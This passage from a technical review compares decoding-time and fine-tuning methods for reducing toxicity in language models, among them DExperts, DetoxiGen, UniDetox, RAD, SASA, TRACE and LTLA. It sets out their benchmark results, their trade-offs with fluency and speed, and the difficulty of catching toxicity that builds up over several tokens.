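| Non-toxic expert writing alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| Further training on non-toxic web text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, toxic model only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 |
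| DExperts, toxic model and expert | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |
| DetoxiGen | 0.254 | 0.115 | 27.54 | 0.86 |

The toxic model alone reduced toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.191. If every continuation were equally likely to be toxic, the share of toxic continuations would have fallen from about 2.9% to 0.8%. But perplexity doubled, and Distinct-3 fell from 0.85 to 0.73. Adding an expert of the same size reduced toxicity probability further, to 0.128, and restored most of the lost fluency and variety.

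Most of the benefit comes from the difference between the expert's and the toxic model's predictions, not from the quality of the expert's own text. When the expert generated text alone, toxicity probability was still 0.464 and perplexity was 40.61.

The comparison sets the strength α to 2 for both versions. Liu and colleagues varied α from 1.0 to 2.2 for full DExperts and found a smooth trade-off between toxicity and fluency. They don't report this trade-off for the version that uses only the toxic model, which might lose less fluency at a lower α.

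In one example from the paper, the prompt describes a woman who kisses a man, takes "sexy pictures" with him and then watches him do something. Ordinary GPT-2 continued with a sex scene, while DExperts with α = 2 continued with him playing drums on a rooftop patio with his band.

Liu and colleagues also had people compare continuations of 120 prompts. For each prompt, they paired full DExperts with each of four alternatives (GPT-2, PPLM, GeDi and the model trained on non-toxic web text), using two pairs of continuations per alternative. Three crowd workers judged each of the 960 pairs for toxicity, fluency and relevance to the prompt. Against every alternative, the workers rated DExperts less toxic more often than they rated it more toxic. The margin over ordinary GPT-2 was 10 percentage points, and the workers rated the two equally fluent.

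That margin and the much larger fall in toxicity probability measure different things. Most single continuations of a non-toxic prompt are harmless with or without DExperts, so many pairs should end in a tie. The more important limitation is that the raters never saw text from the version without the expert, which had much worse perplexity.

Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, ran a separate human evaluation while testing their own method. On a scale from 1 to 5, annotators rated the toxicity of GPT-2's text at 1.66 and DExperts' at 1.25. Fluency fell slightly, from 3.86 to 3.71. The paper copies its main automatic scores for DExperts from Liu and colleagues, but it also reports results on 175 RealToxicityPrompts sentences that contain gendered words. On these, DExperts reduced toxicity probability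 from 0.714 to 0.197 and raised perplexity from 24.57 to 30.82, broadly in line with the original results.

DExperts worked about as well in Liu and colleagues' test on GPT-3, where toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111.

These DExperts toxicity tests all used mostly harmless prompts. Liu and colleagues' sentiment experiments suggest that a toxic model alone may struggle with hostile ones. They selected 2,500 prompts that GPT-2 Large had continued negatively 25 times out of 25, then tried to steer it toward positive text. They got positive continuations 4% of the time when they used only an anti-expert, a model trained on negative movie reviews. Adding a positive expert and steering more strongly raised this to 36%. On neutral prompts, the corresponding figures were 61% and 94%.

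After a strongly negative prompt, the base model and the negative model probably make similar predictions, so comparing them gives little information about which words to avoid. The same problem could arise with toxic prompts.

### DetoxiGen and control strength

DetoxiGen has the lowest toxicity in the table and nearly the same perplexity as ordinary GPT-2, without using an expert model. The improvement is somewhat smaller than it looks, because Niu and colleagues took the untreated GPT-2 figures from Liu and colleagues. When Niu and colleagues ran GPT-2 Large themselves on 1,000 validation prompts, its toxicity probability was 0.400, not 0.520, possibly because Perspective API had changed between the two papers. DetoxiGen's 0.115 is 71% lower than the figure from their own run and 78% lower than the borrowed one.

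The table shows toxicity probability on the validation prompts for some of the strengths tested, with perplexity in parentheses. The figures for the untreated model come from a separate run on the validation set.

| Strength $c$ | GPT-2 Large | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No toxic model | 0.400 (25.05) | 0.285 (19.65) |
| 1 | 0.172 (22.47) | 0.160 (19.88) |
| 3 | 0.146 (24.66) | 0.108 (21.20) |
| 5 | 0.115 (26.65) | 0.104 (22.31) |
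| 7 | 0.121 (28.19) | 0.106 (23.13) |
| 9 | 0.108 (29.59) | 0.097 (23.88) |

Most of the reduction in toxicity happens at the weakest setting. For GPT-2 Large, perplexity at $c$ = 1 is lower than with no toxic model, probably as a side effect of removing candidates. At $c$ = 1, the subtraction rule removes any word whose probability under the toxic model is at least twice its probability under the base model. A word with a base probability above 0.5 can't meet that condition, so the rule mostly removes less likely words, much as a stricter cut-off would.

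Above $c$ = 5, perplexity keeps rising, but GPT-2's toxicity probability stays between 0.108 and 0.128. With 1,000 prompts, each of these probabilities has a standard error of about 0.01, so the differences are too small to tell which of these settings reduces toxicity most. A user who cares about fluency could reasonably choose $c$ between 1 and 3.

The version of DExperts with only a toxic model is a useful comparison, because it used the same base model, almost the same toxic comments and the same top-p setting. Its perplexity was 52.02, against 27.54 for DetoxiGen. Two differences could explain this:

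- The subtraction rule limits how much an improbable word can gain, while the $P^3/Q^2$ weight in DExperts doesn't.
- DetoxiGen's toxic model is the base model with 100 virtual tokens in front, so it probably stays closer to the base model's ordinary predictions than a fully fine-tuned copy does.

Niu and colleagues attribute the good match between the two models to shared weights, but their own results suggest that the formula matters more. Perplexity was only 25.77 when they steered GPT-2 Large with a toxic version of GPT-2 Small, which shares no weights with it. They give no figures for the early experiments in which probabilities worked better than logits. Testing both formulas with both kinds of toxic model would settle the question.

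Low perplexity can also indicate dull, repetitive text, but DetoxiGen's Distinct-3 of 0.86 makes that unlikely. The paper includes no human evaluation, so its claim of better fluency depends on these two automatic measures.

A stronger penalty also reduces fluency when the toxic predictions come from a written instruction. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024) reports results for Schick and colleagues' method on GPT-2 Large with the harder prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Raising the penalty λ from 10 to 100 lowered the toxicity rate from 0.394 to 0.243 and raised perplexity from 14.3 to 23.5.

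### Speed and memory

Self-detoxification increased the time per token by about 40%, from 0.043 to 0.061 seconds. The slowdown was this small because Xu and colleagues used GPT-2 Small as the toxic model. When Liu and colleagues used a toxic model as large as the base model, generating 20 tokens took 0.248 seconds instead of 0.094, or 2.6 times as long.

Timings from different papers are hard to compare. PPLM was about 8 times slower than ordinary GPT-2 in Xu and colleagues' test but 270 times slower in Liu and colleagues'. In both papers, re-ranking was much faster than PPLM, which calculates gradients for every token.

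Memory can matter more than speed, since every extra model has to be loaded. Yang and colleagues measured 4.46 gigabytes for GPT-2 Large alone and 11.53 gigabytes for DExperts with its two helper models. DetoxiGen avoids most of this extra memory use by reusing the base model's weights. Niu and colleagues give no timings for DetoxiGen.

### Re-ranking on Llama 2, OPT and Falcon

DetoxiGen also reduced toxicity in the untuned versions of Llama 2. With shared weights, toxicity probability fell from 0.285 to 0.104 for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 0.275 to 0.112 for the 13-billion-parameter model and from 0.276 to 0.157 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Perplexity rose by 17% to 19% across the three models.

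In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) ran the widest test of re-ranking with only a toxic model, using DExperts without its expert as a baseline for their own method. They fine-tuned a toxic copy of each of four base models on 25,150 examples of hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, which took about 23.5 GPU hours in total. The test prompts came from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups, many of which are hateful but contain no rude words.

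The table shows the probability of toxicity, as measured by Perspective API, for the four categories used in training. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, included to check whether the treatment reduced the model's knowledge. The UniDetox rows are for the version trained at the higher of two learning rates.

| Base model | Treatment | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct-3 | MMLU accuracy |
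|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | None | 0.68 | 17.30 | 0.44 | 34.4% |
| OPT 6.7B | Re-ranking | 0.44 | 28.19 | 0.38 | 35.4% |
| OPT 6.7B | UniDetox | 0.13 | 10.62 | 0.30 | 30.2% |
| Falcon 7B | None | 0.44 | 10.69 | 0.46 | 39.3% |
| Falcon 7B | Re-ranking | 0.11 | 28.71 | 0.39 | 37.9% |
| Falcon 7B | UniDetox | 0.17 | 7.85 | 0.25 | 34.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.42 | 8.56 | 0.45 | 41.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Re-ranking | 0.26 | 9.91 | 0.41 | 39.7% |
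| Llama 2 7B | UniDetox | 0.14 | 7.70 | 0.27 | 36.3% |

Re-ranking lowered toxicity on all three models, so its effect wasn't limited to GPT-2. The reduction ranged from about 35% on OPT to 75% on Falcon. Much of this variation probably comes from how strongly Lu and colleagues applied the method. They chose the strength separately for each model, aiming to keep perplexity within 10% of the highest value UniDetox produced.

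That rule allowed a perplexity of up to about 9.9 for Llama 2 but nearly 35 for Falcon, because one version of UniDetox had reached 31.61 on Falcon. Re-ranking could therefore be much more aggressive on Falcon, where it reduced toxicity more than UniDetox did but nearly tripled perplexity. The OPT result is well above the limit implied by the rule, and the paper doesn't explain why.

The results for the fourth model, GPT-2 XL, show how much the choice of strength matters. Lu and colleagues used a strength of only 0.1, and toxicity probability fell only slightly, from 0.41 to 0.37. At a strength of 1.8, GPT-2 XL's perplexity rose to 69.27, compared with 25.92 for OPT. Anyone who applies the method to a new base model has to tune the strength again.

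The reductions were smaller when measured with Detoxify, an open-source classifier that Lu and colleagues used for their main results. By this measure, Llama 2's output had a toxicity probability of 0.58 without re-ranking and 0.45 with it.

### Using the toxic model to make training text

UniDetox uses a toxic model only to create training data. Lu and colleagues sampled 640 short texts from GPT-2 XL, scoring tokens by $P/Q$ with a toxic copy of the model and considering only tokens at least one-tenth as probable as the top token. They then fine-tuned other models on these texts. The same texts work for any model, whatever its vocabulary, and the fine-tuned model runs at its normal speed.

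The direct evidence about live re-ranking is in the re-ranking rows of the table. UniDetox gives only indirect evidence because it adds a training step, so the toxicity of its finished model depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps as well as on the scoring rule.

The high learning rate had clear drawbacks. Training ran for 3,000 steps of eight texts each, or about 37 passes through the same 640 texts. UniDetox had lower perplexity than the untreated models, but its Distinct-3 was also much lower, so its text was more predictable partly because it was more repetitive. MMLU accuracy fell by 4 to 5 percentage points, compared with at most 2 for live re-ranking.

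Some of UniDetox's benefit also doesn't come from the toxic model. As a control, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on ordinary samples from GPT-2 XL at the lower learning rate. This reduced OPT's toxicity probability from 0.68 to 0.48 and Falcon's from 0.44 to 0.33, but left Llama 2's at 0.42. UniDetox at the same learning rate reached 0.37, 0.20 and 0.35, though with more training steps. The toxic model therefore seems to help, but to account for only part of the reduction shown in the table. There is no such control for the higher learning rate.

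The evidence from Soft Contrastive Decoding is just as indirect, because Shao and colleagues also measured toxicity in models trained on its output. For their main results, they made 18 rewrites of each hateful post at various temperatures and kept the one with the best combination of low toxicity and similarity to the original. They then fine-tuned other models on 640 of these rewrites.

The table compares the fine-tuned models with their own runs of DExperts, using Detoxify's toxicity probability on the trained categories.

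| Base model | Untreated | DExperts | Fine-tuned on rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.16 |

The DExperts results are close to those of Lu and colleagues, who found 0.30 for Falcon and 0.45 for Llama 2 with the same classifier. This is some evidence that the live results can be reproduced. However, the two sets of results may not be fully independent, because both papers report identical perplexity, variety and MMLU figures for GPT-2 XL.

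For Llama 2, OPT and Falcon, most of the reduction in toxicity shown in the last column came from the rewriting rather than the toxic model. When Shao and colleagues left out the toxic model and relied on the rewriting instruction, fine-tuning on the rewrites still reduced toxicity probability to 0.25 for Llama 2, 0.19 for OPT and 0.18 for Falcon. Using the toxic model lowered these figures by a further 0.09, 0.03 and 0.05, respectively.

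GPT-2 XL showed the opposite pattern in the experiment described earlier. The instruction alone barely reduced toxicity, and most of the reduction came from the toxic model. That experiment used a single rewrite of each post at one temperature, so the toxic model may matter most when there are no other rewrites to choose from. The selection step also uses Detoxify, the same classifier that scores the final result, so the whole pipeline looks better than it might under an independent classifier.

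The fine-tuned models wrote less varied text. Distinct-3 fell by roughly half (from 0.44 to 0.21 for Llama 2), and Llama 2's perplexity rose from 7.46 to 18.42. GPT-2 XL also stopped early more often. The share of its continuations with ten tokens or fewer rose from about 4.6% to 9.1%, and shorter texts have less room for toxic words.

The rewriting can also change what a post means. In one of the paper's examples, an angry complaint about foreigners became "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on", which means the opposite. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that text quality suffers and that they did not carry out a systematic human evaluation.

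The experiments also included fine-tuning two newer models without assistant training. Toxicity probability fell from 0.39 to 0.20 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.55 to 0.20 for Llama 3.1 8B, while MMLU accuracy dropped by about 3 points for each. UniDetox lowered toxicity probability only to 0.38 for Qwen2.5, but to 0.35 for Llama 3.1. The paper doesn't report results for live re-ranking on either model.

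### Instruction-tuned models

There is little evidence on assistant models. Lu and colleagues tested re-ranking with a toxic model on Llama 2 7B Chat. Before re-ranking, the chat model's toxicity probability was 0.39 on the categories the toxic model was trained on, compared with 0.58 for the untuned version. On prompts about disability, which the toxic model's training data didn't cover, re-ranking lowered the chat model's toxicity probability from 0.26 to 0.18. MMLU accuracy stayed at about 43%, but perplexity more than doubled, from 3.77 to 8.55.

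The chat model's low starting perplexity shows that its text is predictable. Because the model puts so much probability on a few tokens, even a modest penalty can push the sampler toward words it would rarely have chosen. The higher perplexity doesn't necessarily mean that readers would find the text worse, and the experiments did not include reader ratings of quality.

A simpler option is to tell the model to be respectful and avoid harmful content. On the disability prompts, two such instructions left the chat model's toxicity probability almost unchanged, at 0.27 and 0.26. On the untuned GPT-2 XL, the longer instruction, which listed kinds of harmful content to avoid, raised toxicity probability on the trained categories from 0.53 to 0.63. This fits Schick and colleagues' warning that naming an unwanted topic can lead a model to write about it.

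Fine-tuning can also undo some of a chat model's safety training. UniDetox at the lower learning rate raised Llama 2 Chat's toxicity probability from 0.39 to 0.44 on the trained categories and from 0.26 to 0.30 on disability. The higher learning rate reduced the probability on disability to 0.13, but MMLU accuracy fell from 43.4% to 36.3%. Re-ranking doesn't change the chat model's weights, so it can't cause this kind of lasting damage.

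## Toxicity that builds up over several tokens

Re-ranking chooses one token at a time, so it can produce a toxic sentence even if no single choice looked bad. Whether it avoids such a sentence depends on how well the toxic model's score for the next token reflects the text likely to follow.

### Four hard cases

A demeaning sentence can consist entirely of ordinary words. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) gives an example in the style of the ToxiGen collection, the claim that most members of some group "are poor because they don't value education". Suppose the toxic model makes each of ten words in such a sentence 1.3 times as likely as the base model does. Many harmless words reach that ratio, so none of the ten stands out, but the toxic model makes the whole sequence $1.3^{10} \approx 14$ times as likely.

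Sometimes a single ordinary word makes a response toxic. In *MIL-Decoding*, Zhang and Wan (2023) tested 40 questions on sensitive topics, such as "Are people with mental illness crazy?", where answering "yes" is enough to demean people. The toxicity probability was 0.40 for untreated GPT-2 Medium and 0.45 with DExperts, a difference of two questions, so DExperts had no visible benefit.

The same word can also be toxic in one context and harmless in another. "Stupid" and "rubbish" are insults only when aimed at someone, and a filter that blocks "kill" also blocks a sentence about killing cancer cells. A toxic model handles this better than a word list because the probabilities it assigns to tokens depend on the prefix.

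A slur may also be split into several tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "mofo's", a softened obscenity, into "m", "of", "o" and "'s", and the name "Tucker" into "T" and "ucker". When Zhang and Wan scored the toxicity of each token in a sentence containing both, "ucker" scored high, probably because it often occurs with swearwords.

Splitting a slur into several tokens spreads the toxic model's evidence over several steps without reducing the total. Suppose a slur has a probability of 0.01 under the base model and 0.20 under the toxic model, and its first fragment also begins some harmless words that total 0.04 under both. The fragment is then 4.8 times as likely under the toxic model (0.24 against 0.05). Once the fragment has appeared, the rest of the slur is about 4.2 times as likely under the toxic model (0.83 against 0.20). The two ratios multiply to 20, the same as the ratio for the whole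 slur.

Splitting the slur into several tokens lowers the probability of harmless words that start with the same fragment. Weighting by $P^2/Q$ divides the fragment's probability by 4.8, although four-fifths of the words it begins are harmless. The second step reverses little of this reduction, so the harmless words end up with about a quarter of their original probability, before any rescaling at the first step. If the slur were a single token, their weights wouldn't change.

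The last case is a prefix that leaves no good way to continue. In one of Zhang and Wan's examples, GPT-2 followed "like a" with an insult. Their method avoided the insult by choosing "rejecter", which makes no sense there. It would have been better to avoid "like a". They list this as a limitation of their method, which only predicts the toxicity of the next token.

### When a next-token score is enough

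The counterargument is that the toxic model has learned from complete toxic texts, so it gives high probability to the words that tend to come before an insult, such as "her" in "he grabbed her", as well as to the insult itself. If its predictions are accurate, re-ranking doesn't need to look ahead.

Suppose the base model gives "a" and "he" a probability of 0.5 each after "He drives like". After "a", an insult follows 90% of the time and an odd but harmless word 10% of the time. After "he", a swearword follows 10% of the time and "owns" 90% of the time. Half of the texts are then toxic, and 90% of the toxic ones begin with "a". An accurate toxic model therefore gives "a" a probability of 0.9, although the word itself is harmless.

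In the Bayesian reading of the subtraction rule, the right strength is $c = \pi/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the text is toxic. After each token, $\pi$ becomes $\pi Q/P$. The table compares this changing strength with a fixed strength of 1, which is correct for the first word.

| Prefix | Next word | P | Q | π | Result with $c$ fixed at 1 | Result with $c$ updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
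| "He drives like" | "a" | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "He drives like a" | Insult | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| "He drives like he" | Swearword | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

With the updated strength, the method produces only the base model's non-toxic texts, in their original proportions. If the strength stays fixed, the insult still follows "a" 80% of the time, so 8% of all texts contain it. The fixed correction is too weak because the toxic model and the base model nearly agree after "a", and $c$ would have to rise to 9 to compensate.

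Accuracy matters as much as strength. Suppose the toxic model had learned which words are rude but not what leads up to them, and gave "a" a probability of 0.5. Half of the texts would then begin with "a", where the only alternative to the insult is the odd word. The output would be non-toxic, but half of the texts would be odd instead of a tenth. Poor foresight can therefore damage the text even when the toxicity scores look good.

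Using a higher fixed strength everywhere isn't a good solution. At $c$ = 9, the subtraction rule removes any word that the toxic model makes at least 11% more likely, even in harmless sentences. Even a strength of 1 can do harm over a longer text. If five words in a sentence have a $Q/P$ of 1.3 and five have a $Q/P$ of 1/1.3, the evidence cancels out and the sentence's probability should stay the same, but a fixed strength of 1 cuts it by more than half.

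A low fixed strength fails on the demeaning sentence from earlier. If π starts at 5%, ten words with a ratio of 1.3 each raise it to 69%. Updating the strength after each word cuts the sentence's probability by two-thirds, while keeping it at 5% cuts the probability by only 15%.

Soft Contrastive Decoding varies its strength, but this doesn't solve the problem because the strength depends only on the gap between the two models' current predictions. Shao and colleagues expect a larger gap to mean a higher risk of toxicity, but in the example the gap is small after "a", where the text is probably toxic, and large after "he", where it probably isn't. A useful update has to accumulate evidence from the whole text.

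Results on hostile prompts fit this analysis. Saglam and Kalogerias ran DExperts, which has a fixed strength, with GPT-2 Large on their challenging prompts. Average maximum toxicity fell from 0.591 to 0.527, a much smaller drop than Liu and colleagues got on non-toxic prompts. The two tests also differed in temperature and number of continuations, so the type of prompt may not explain the whole gap.

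In *TRACE Back from the Future*, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) doubt that it is easy to get a helper model that is accurate enough. To evaluate a prefix, the model must implicitly predict the likely continuations and their properties, and they consider it hard to train a model to do this reliably.

### Implicit toxicity and untrained categories

Surana and colleagues tested DExperts on GPT-2 Small using prompts from ToxiGen, whose statements avoid slurs and profanity. On non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, DExperts had reduced the share of GPT-2's continuations with toxicity scores above 0.5 from 4.2% to zero. On ToxiGen prompts, 1.5% of the continuations generated with DExperts were toxic.

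Surana and colleagues interpret this as brittleness, but the evidence is weak. The ToxiGen continuations could be up to 30 tokens long instead of 20, which left more room for toxic text. But Perspective API scored the continuations, and a politely worded stereotype can score below 0.5, so the true rate may be higher than 1.5%. Surana and colleagues also report that DExperts took ten times as long as GPT-2 alone. Three models of equal size should take about three times as long, so much of that slowdown probably comes from the implementation.

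Shao and colleagues report ToxiGen results separately for the four categories they trained on and for disability, which they left out of training. The table shows how much toxicity probability fell, both with DExperts and after fine-tuning on their rewritten posts. The actual values for disability are in parentheses.

| Base model | DExperts, trained categories | DExperts, disability | Fine-tuned, trained categories | Fine-tuned, disability |
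|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11% | 10% (0.40 to 0.36) | 67% | 53% (0.40 to 0.19) |
| Llama 2 7B | 24% | 35% (0.55 to 0.36) | 73% | 67% (0.55 to 0.18) |
| OPT 6.7B | 24% | 30% (0.84 to 0.59) | 80% | 77% (0.84 to 0.19) |
| Falcon 7B | 51% | 55% (0.56 to 0.25) | 78% | 73% (0.56 to 0.15) |

With DExperts, toxicity fell about as much on disability as on the trained categories, and slightly more on three of the four models. This is better than one might expect given the toxic model's narrow fine-tuning. Contempt for one group is probably worded much like contempt for another, and the toxic model had already been trained on text about disability before it was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning on the rewrites transferred slightly less well, but the differences were small except on GPT-2 XL.

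Disability is only one category, though, and its prompts came from the same collection as the others. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a new category but not a new source of text. They also scored the output with Detoxify, which was trained mostly on explicit examples. A lower score therefore mainly shows that the model wrote fewer openly abusive continuations of ToxiGen's statements, not that it avoided polite stereotypes.

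A toxic model probably needs implicit examples in its training data to recognize implicit toxicity. In *Text Detoxification* (2025), a model trained to rewrite toxic text was weak on subtle cases, which the paper attributes to a lack of such examples. The paper adds that even human annotators find the harm in some of these cases hard to judge.

### Scoring the prefix together with each candidate

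If P is the base model's probability for a candidate $x$, the ideal re-ranking would weight it by

$$P(x) \cdot \Pr(\text{finished text is non-toxic} \mid \text{prefix}, x)$$

Under the Bayesian reading, the second factor is $1 - \pi Q/P$, so a toxic model is one way to estimate it. Other methods train a scorer to directly rate the prefix with each candidate added.

Zhang and Wan's method does this with a small recurrent network. They trained it on comments with one toxicity label each, but it computes its prediction for a comment from scores for every token, so it learns which tokens matter in context. Human raters scored toxicity from 0 to 2 and gave GPT-2 Medium 0.52, DExperts 0.16 and the new method 0.09. Fluency on a five-point scale fell from 3.76 to 3.42 with DExperts and to 3.25 with the new method. On the 40 sensitive questions, where DExperts hadn't helped, the new method lowered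 the probability of toxicity from 0.40 to 0.18.

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, use a language model as the scorer. Their method, RAD, takes the top k candidates, appends each one to the prefix and gives each result a reward ρ between 0 and 1. The candidate's new weight is

$$P(x)\, e^{\beta \rho(x)}$$

where β sets the strength. At β = 50, a reward that is higher by just 0.05 makes a candidate about 12 times as likely relative to another.

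The reward model is GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned on two million comments that people had rated for toxicity. RAD's foresight comes from the training loss. For a comment of $l$ tokens with the true reward $\hat r$, the loss is

$$\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t - \hat r)^2}{l(l+1)/2}$$

where $r_t$ is the model's prediction after $t$ tokens. The model thus has to predict the whole comment's rating from every prefix, with more weight on the later ones. Squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the average rating of all comments that begin the same way. The score for "He drives like a" should therefore reflect how such comments usually end. But the average is over comments that people posted, and the base model might continue the same words differently.

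RAD reduces computation by storing its results for the prefix. Generating 20 new tokens with 20 candidates per step would require processing 4,200 tokens if RAD reprocessed all the generated text for each candidate, but storing the results reduces this to 400. Deng and Raffel estimate that RAD uses 3.4 times as much computation as GPT-2 Large alone, compared with 3.0 times for DExperts. With a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA as the base model, the small reward model adds only 3% more computation.

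RAD also seems to reduce implicit toxicity. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) applied it to Pythia 1B on RealToxicityPrompts and scored the output with a classifier fine-tuned to detect implicit toxicity. Toxicity probability fell from 0.563 to 0.278 with RAD, but only to 0.455 with a word filter. The prompts weren't chosen for implicit toxicity, so the classifier may also have flagged some openly rude text.

Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, do without a separate language model. Their method, SASA, uses the vector that the base model itself computes for the last token of a text, which summarizes everything up to that point. They computed these vectors for about 1.4 million non-toxic and 0.6 million toxic comments, and modeled each group as a bell-shaped cloud around its average ($\mu_1$ for non-toxic, $\mu_2$ for toxic) with a shared spread Σ.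 The best boundary between two such clouds is flat and follows directly from a formula:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\,\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{\mu_1 + \mu_2}{2}$$

A text with vector $g$ lies on the non-toxic side if $w^\top (g - b)$ is positive. Dividing this number by the length of $w$ gives the distance from the boundary, called the margin. SASA computes the margin for the prefix plus each candidate, uses a softmax to turn the margins into numbers that sum to 1, and puts these in place of ρ in RAD's formula. In one example, where the prefix is a string of insults ending in "I wish you", SASA lowers the probability of "die" from 0.03 to 0.003.

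Ko and colleagues prove that this weighting is the best compromise between achieving a high expected score and staying close to the base model's distribution. The proof takes the scores as given and covers one token at a time, so it doesn't show that the finished text is the least toxic available.

The table compares the average maximum toxicity of RAD and SASA in the paper's experiments, at settings with similar perplexity. Perplexity is in parentheses where the paper states it. The toxic prompts are the "challenging" part of RealToxicityPrompts.

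| Base model and prompts | Untreated | RAD | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, non-toxic | 0.327 (6.6) | 0.114 (10.1) | 0.191 (10.2) |
| Llama 2 7B, non-toxic | 0.323 (5.1) | 0.143 (6.4) | 0.188 (7.0) |
| Llama 2 7B, toxic | 0.870 (5.3) | 0.481 (7.3) | 0.426 (7.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, toxic | 0.727 | 0.408 (7.4) | 0.283 (7.4) |

SASA can reach lower toxicity than RAD on the non-toxic prompts, but only with higher perplexity. RAD is better on those prompts when perplexity is similar, although SASA is better on the toxic prompts at these settings. SASA's largest advantage is on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. Ko and colleagues suggest that the internal vectors of instruction-tuned models carry more information about toxicity.

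The toxicity that SASA fails to remove on toxic prompts seems to be mostly plain swearing. Also blocking 403 words lowered its toxicity score on Llama 2 from 0.426 to 0.178, but raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7.

SASA computes a vector only for candidates in the top-p set. With GPT-2 Large, a run took 2.9 hours with SASA, 2.1 hours without detoxification and 5.5 hours with RAD. With Llama 2, the times were 3.1, 2.9 and 5.6 hours respectively. The RAD runs didn't reuse stored computation for the prefix, so RAD could run faster than these timings suggest.

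In later tests by Saglam and Kalogerias at a temperature of 0.1, SASA lowered GPT-2 Large's average maximum toxicity on challenging prompts only from 0.591 to 0.579 at best, while RAD reached 0.134. They say the distribution is so peaked at this temperature that SASA's adjustments can't move enough probability. RAD started from the same distribution, so the size of the adjustments must matter too. SASA's scores have to sum to 1 over the candidates, so the gaps between them are small when many candidates have similar margins.

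### Estimating how the text will continue

RAD and SASA learn to assess the toxicity of unfinished text. TRACE, a method by Weng and colleagues, instead calculates the average toxicity of all possible continuations, using a simplified copy of the base model to make this calculation feasible.

The simplified copy is a hidden Markov model, which is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states. At each step it emits a token that depends only on its current state, then moves to a new state at random. Later tokens depend on earlier ones only through the current state, so the model can account for every continuation without listing them. Weng and colleagues train it once to imitate the base model and can then reuse it for any attribute.

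The toxicity classifier has to be simple as well. It gives each token $x$ a weight $w(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the product of the weights is the probability that the text is non-toxic. If $V_t(z)$ is the expected product of the weights of all tokens after position $t$ when the hidden state is $z$, then

$$V_t(z) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z) \left[\sum_x p(x \mid z')\, w(x)\right] V_{t+1}(z')$$

The calculation starts at the end of the text, where $V$ is 1, and works backward. The results don't depend on the prefix, so the method computes them once and stores them. During generation, it only has to track the probabilities of the hidden states.

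In the "He drives like" example, if the insult and the swearword each have a weight of 0.1 and every other word has a weight of 1, the expected weight is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 after "a" and 0.91 after "he". Multiplying these by the base probabilities of 0.5 and rescaling lowers the probability of "a" to 0.17 before anything rude has appeared.

TRACE adds only about 10% to decoding time. Its weakness is that its classifier gives a word the same weight in every sentence. "Kill" counts the same in a threat as in a sentence about killing cancer cells, and the classifier can't detect a stereotype that arises only from a combination of ordinary words. TRACE therefore helps with prefixes that lead to rude words, but much less with implicit toxicity.

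The hidden Markov model is also poor at using the prefix. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, tested it on "they fired the coach after just one" and "they fired the employee after just one". It predicted almost the same next words for both, although "season" fits only the first. Their method, LTLA, passes the base model's vector for the prefix through one extra layer to set the probabilities of the hidden states. The backward calculation stays the same, so LTLA can still store its results.

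This improves the forecasts, but the hidden state can carry only a limited amount of information. Yidou-Weng and colleagues prove that the information shared between the prefix and the predicted continuation can't exceed the logarithm of the number of states. They typically use 4,096 states, so the forecast can use at most 12 bits of information from the prefix.

The table shows their results for GPT-2 Large on RealToxicityPrompts.

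| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 | 0.86 |
| TRACE | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.83 | 0.85 |
| LTLA | 0.152 | 0.015 | 29.81 | 0.85 |

LTLA lowered toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.015 and added 14% to decoding time. The paper calls both toxicity figures "average" in one place and "maximum" in another, but its full results list them as probabilities. Nearly all of the reduction comes from looking ahead, since TRACE, which also looks ahead but lacks LTLA's better reading of the prefix, reached 0.016.

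DExperts' 0.128 isn't directly comparable, because untreated GPT-2 scored about twice as high in that test. The token weights come from Perspective API scores, and Perspective API also graded the output, which gives both methods an advantage over methods trained on human labels.

In a longer test, GPT-2 Large wrote continuations of 1,000 tokens while LTLA looked 128 tokens ahead. Average maximum toxicity fell from 0.369 to 0.156, and perplexity barely changed (13.74 untreated, 13.65 with LTLA). A second measure fell from 0.226 to 0.006; it is labeled average toxicity but is probably the toxicity probability again. Oddly, untreated GPT-2 scored no higher here than on short texts, even though longer texts have more room for an insult. If the classifier scored each long text as a whole, one bad sentence may have had little effect on the score.

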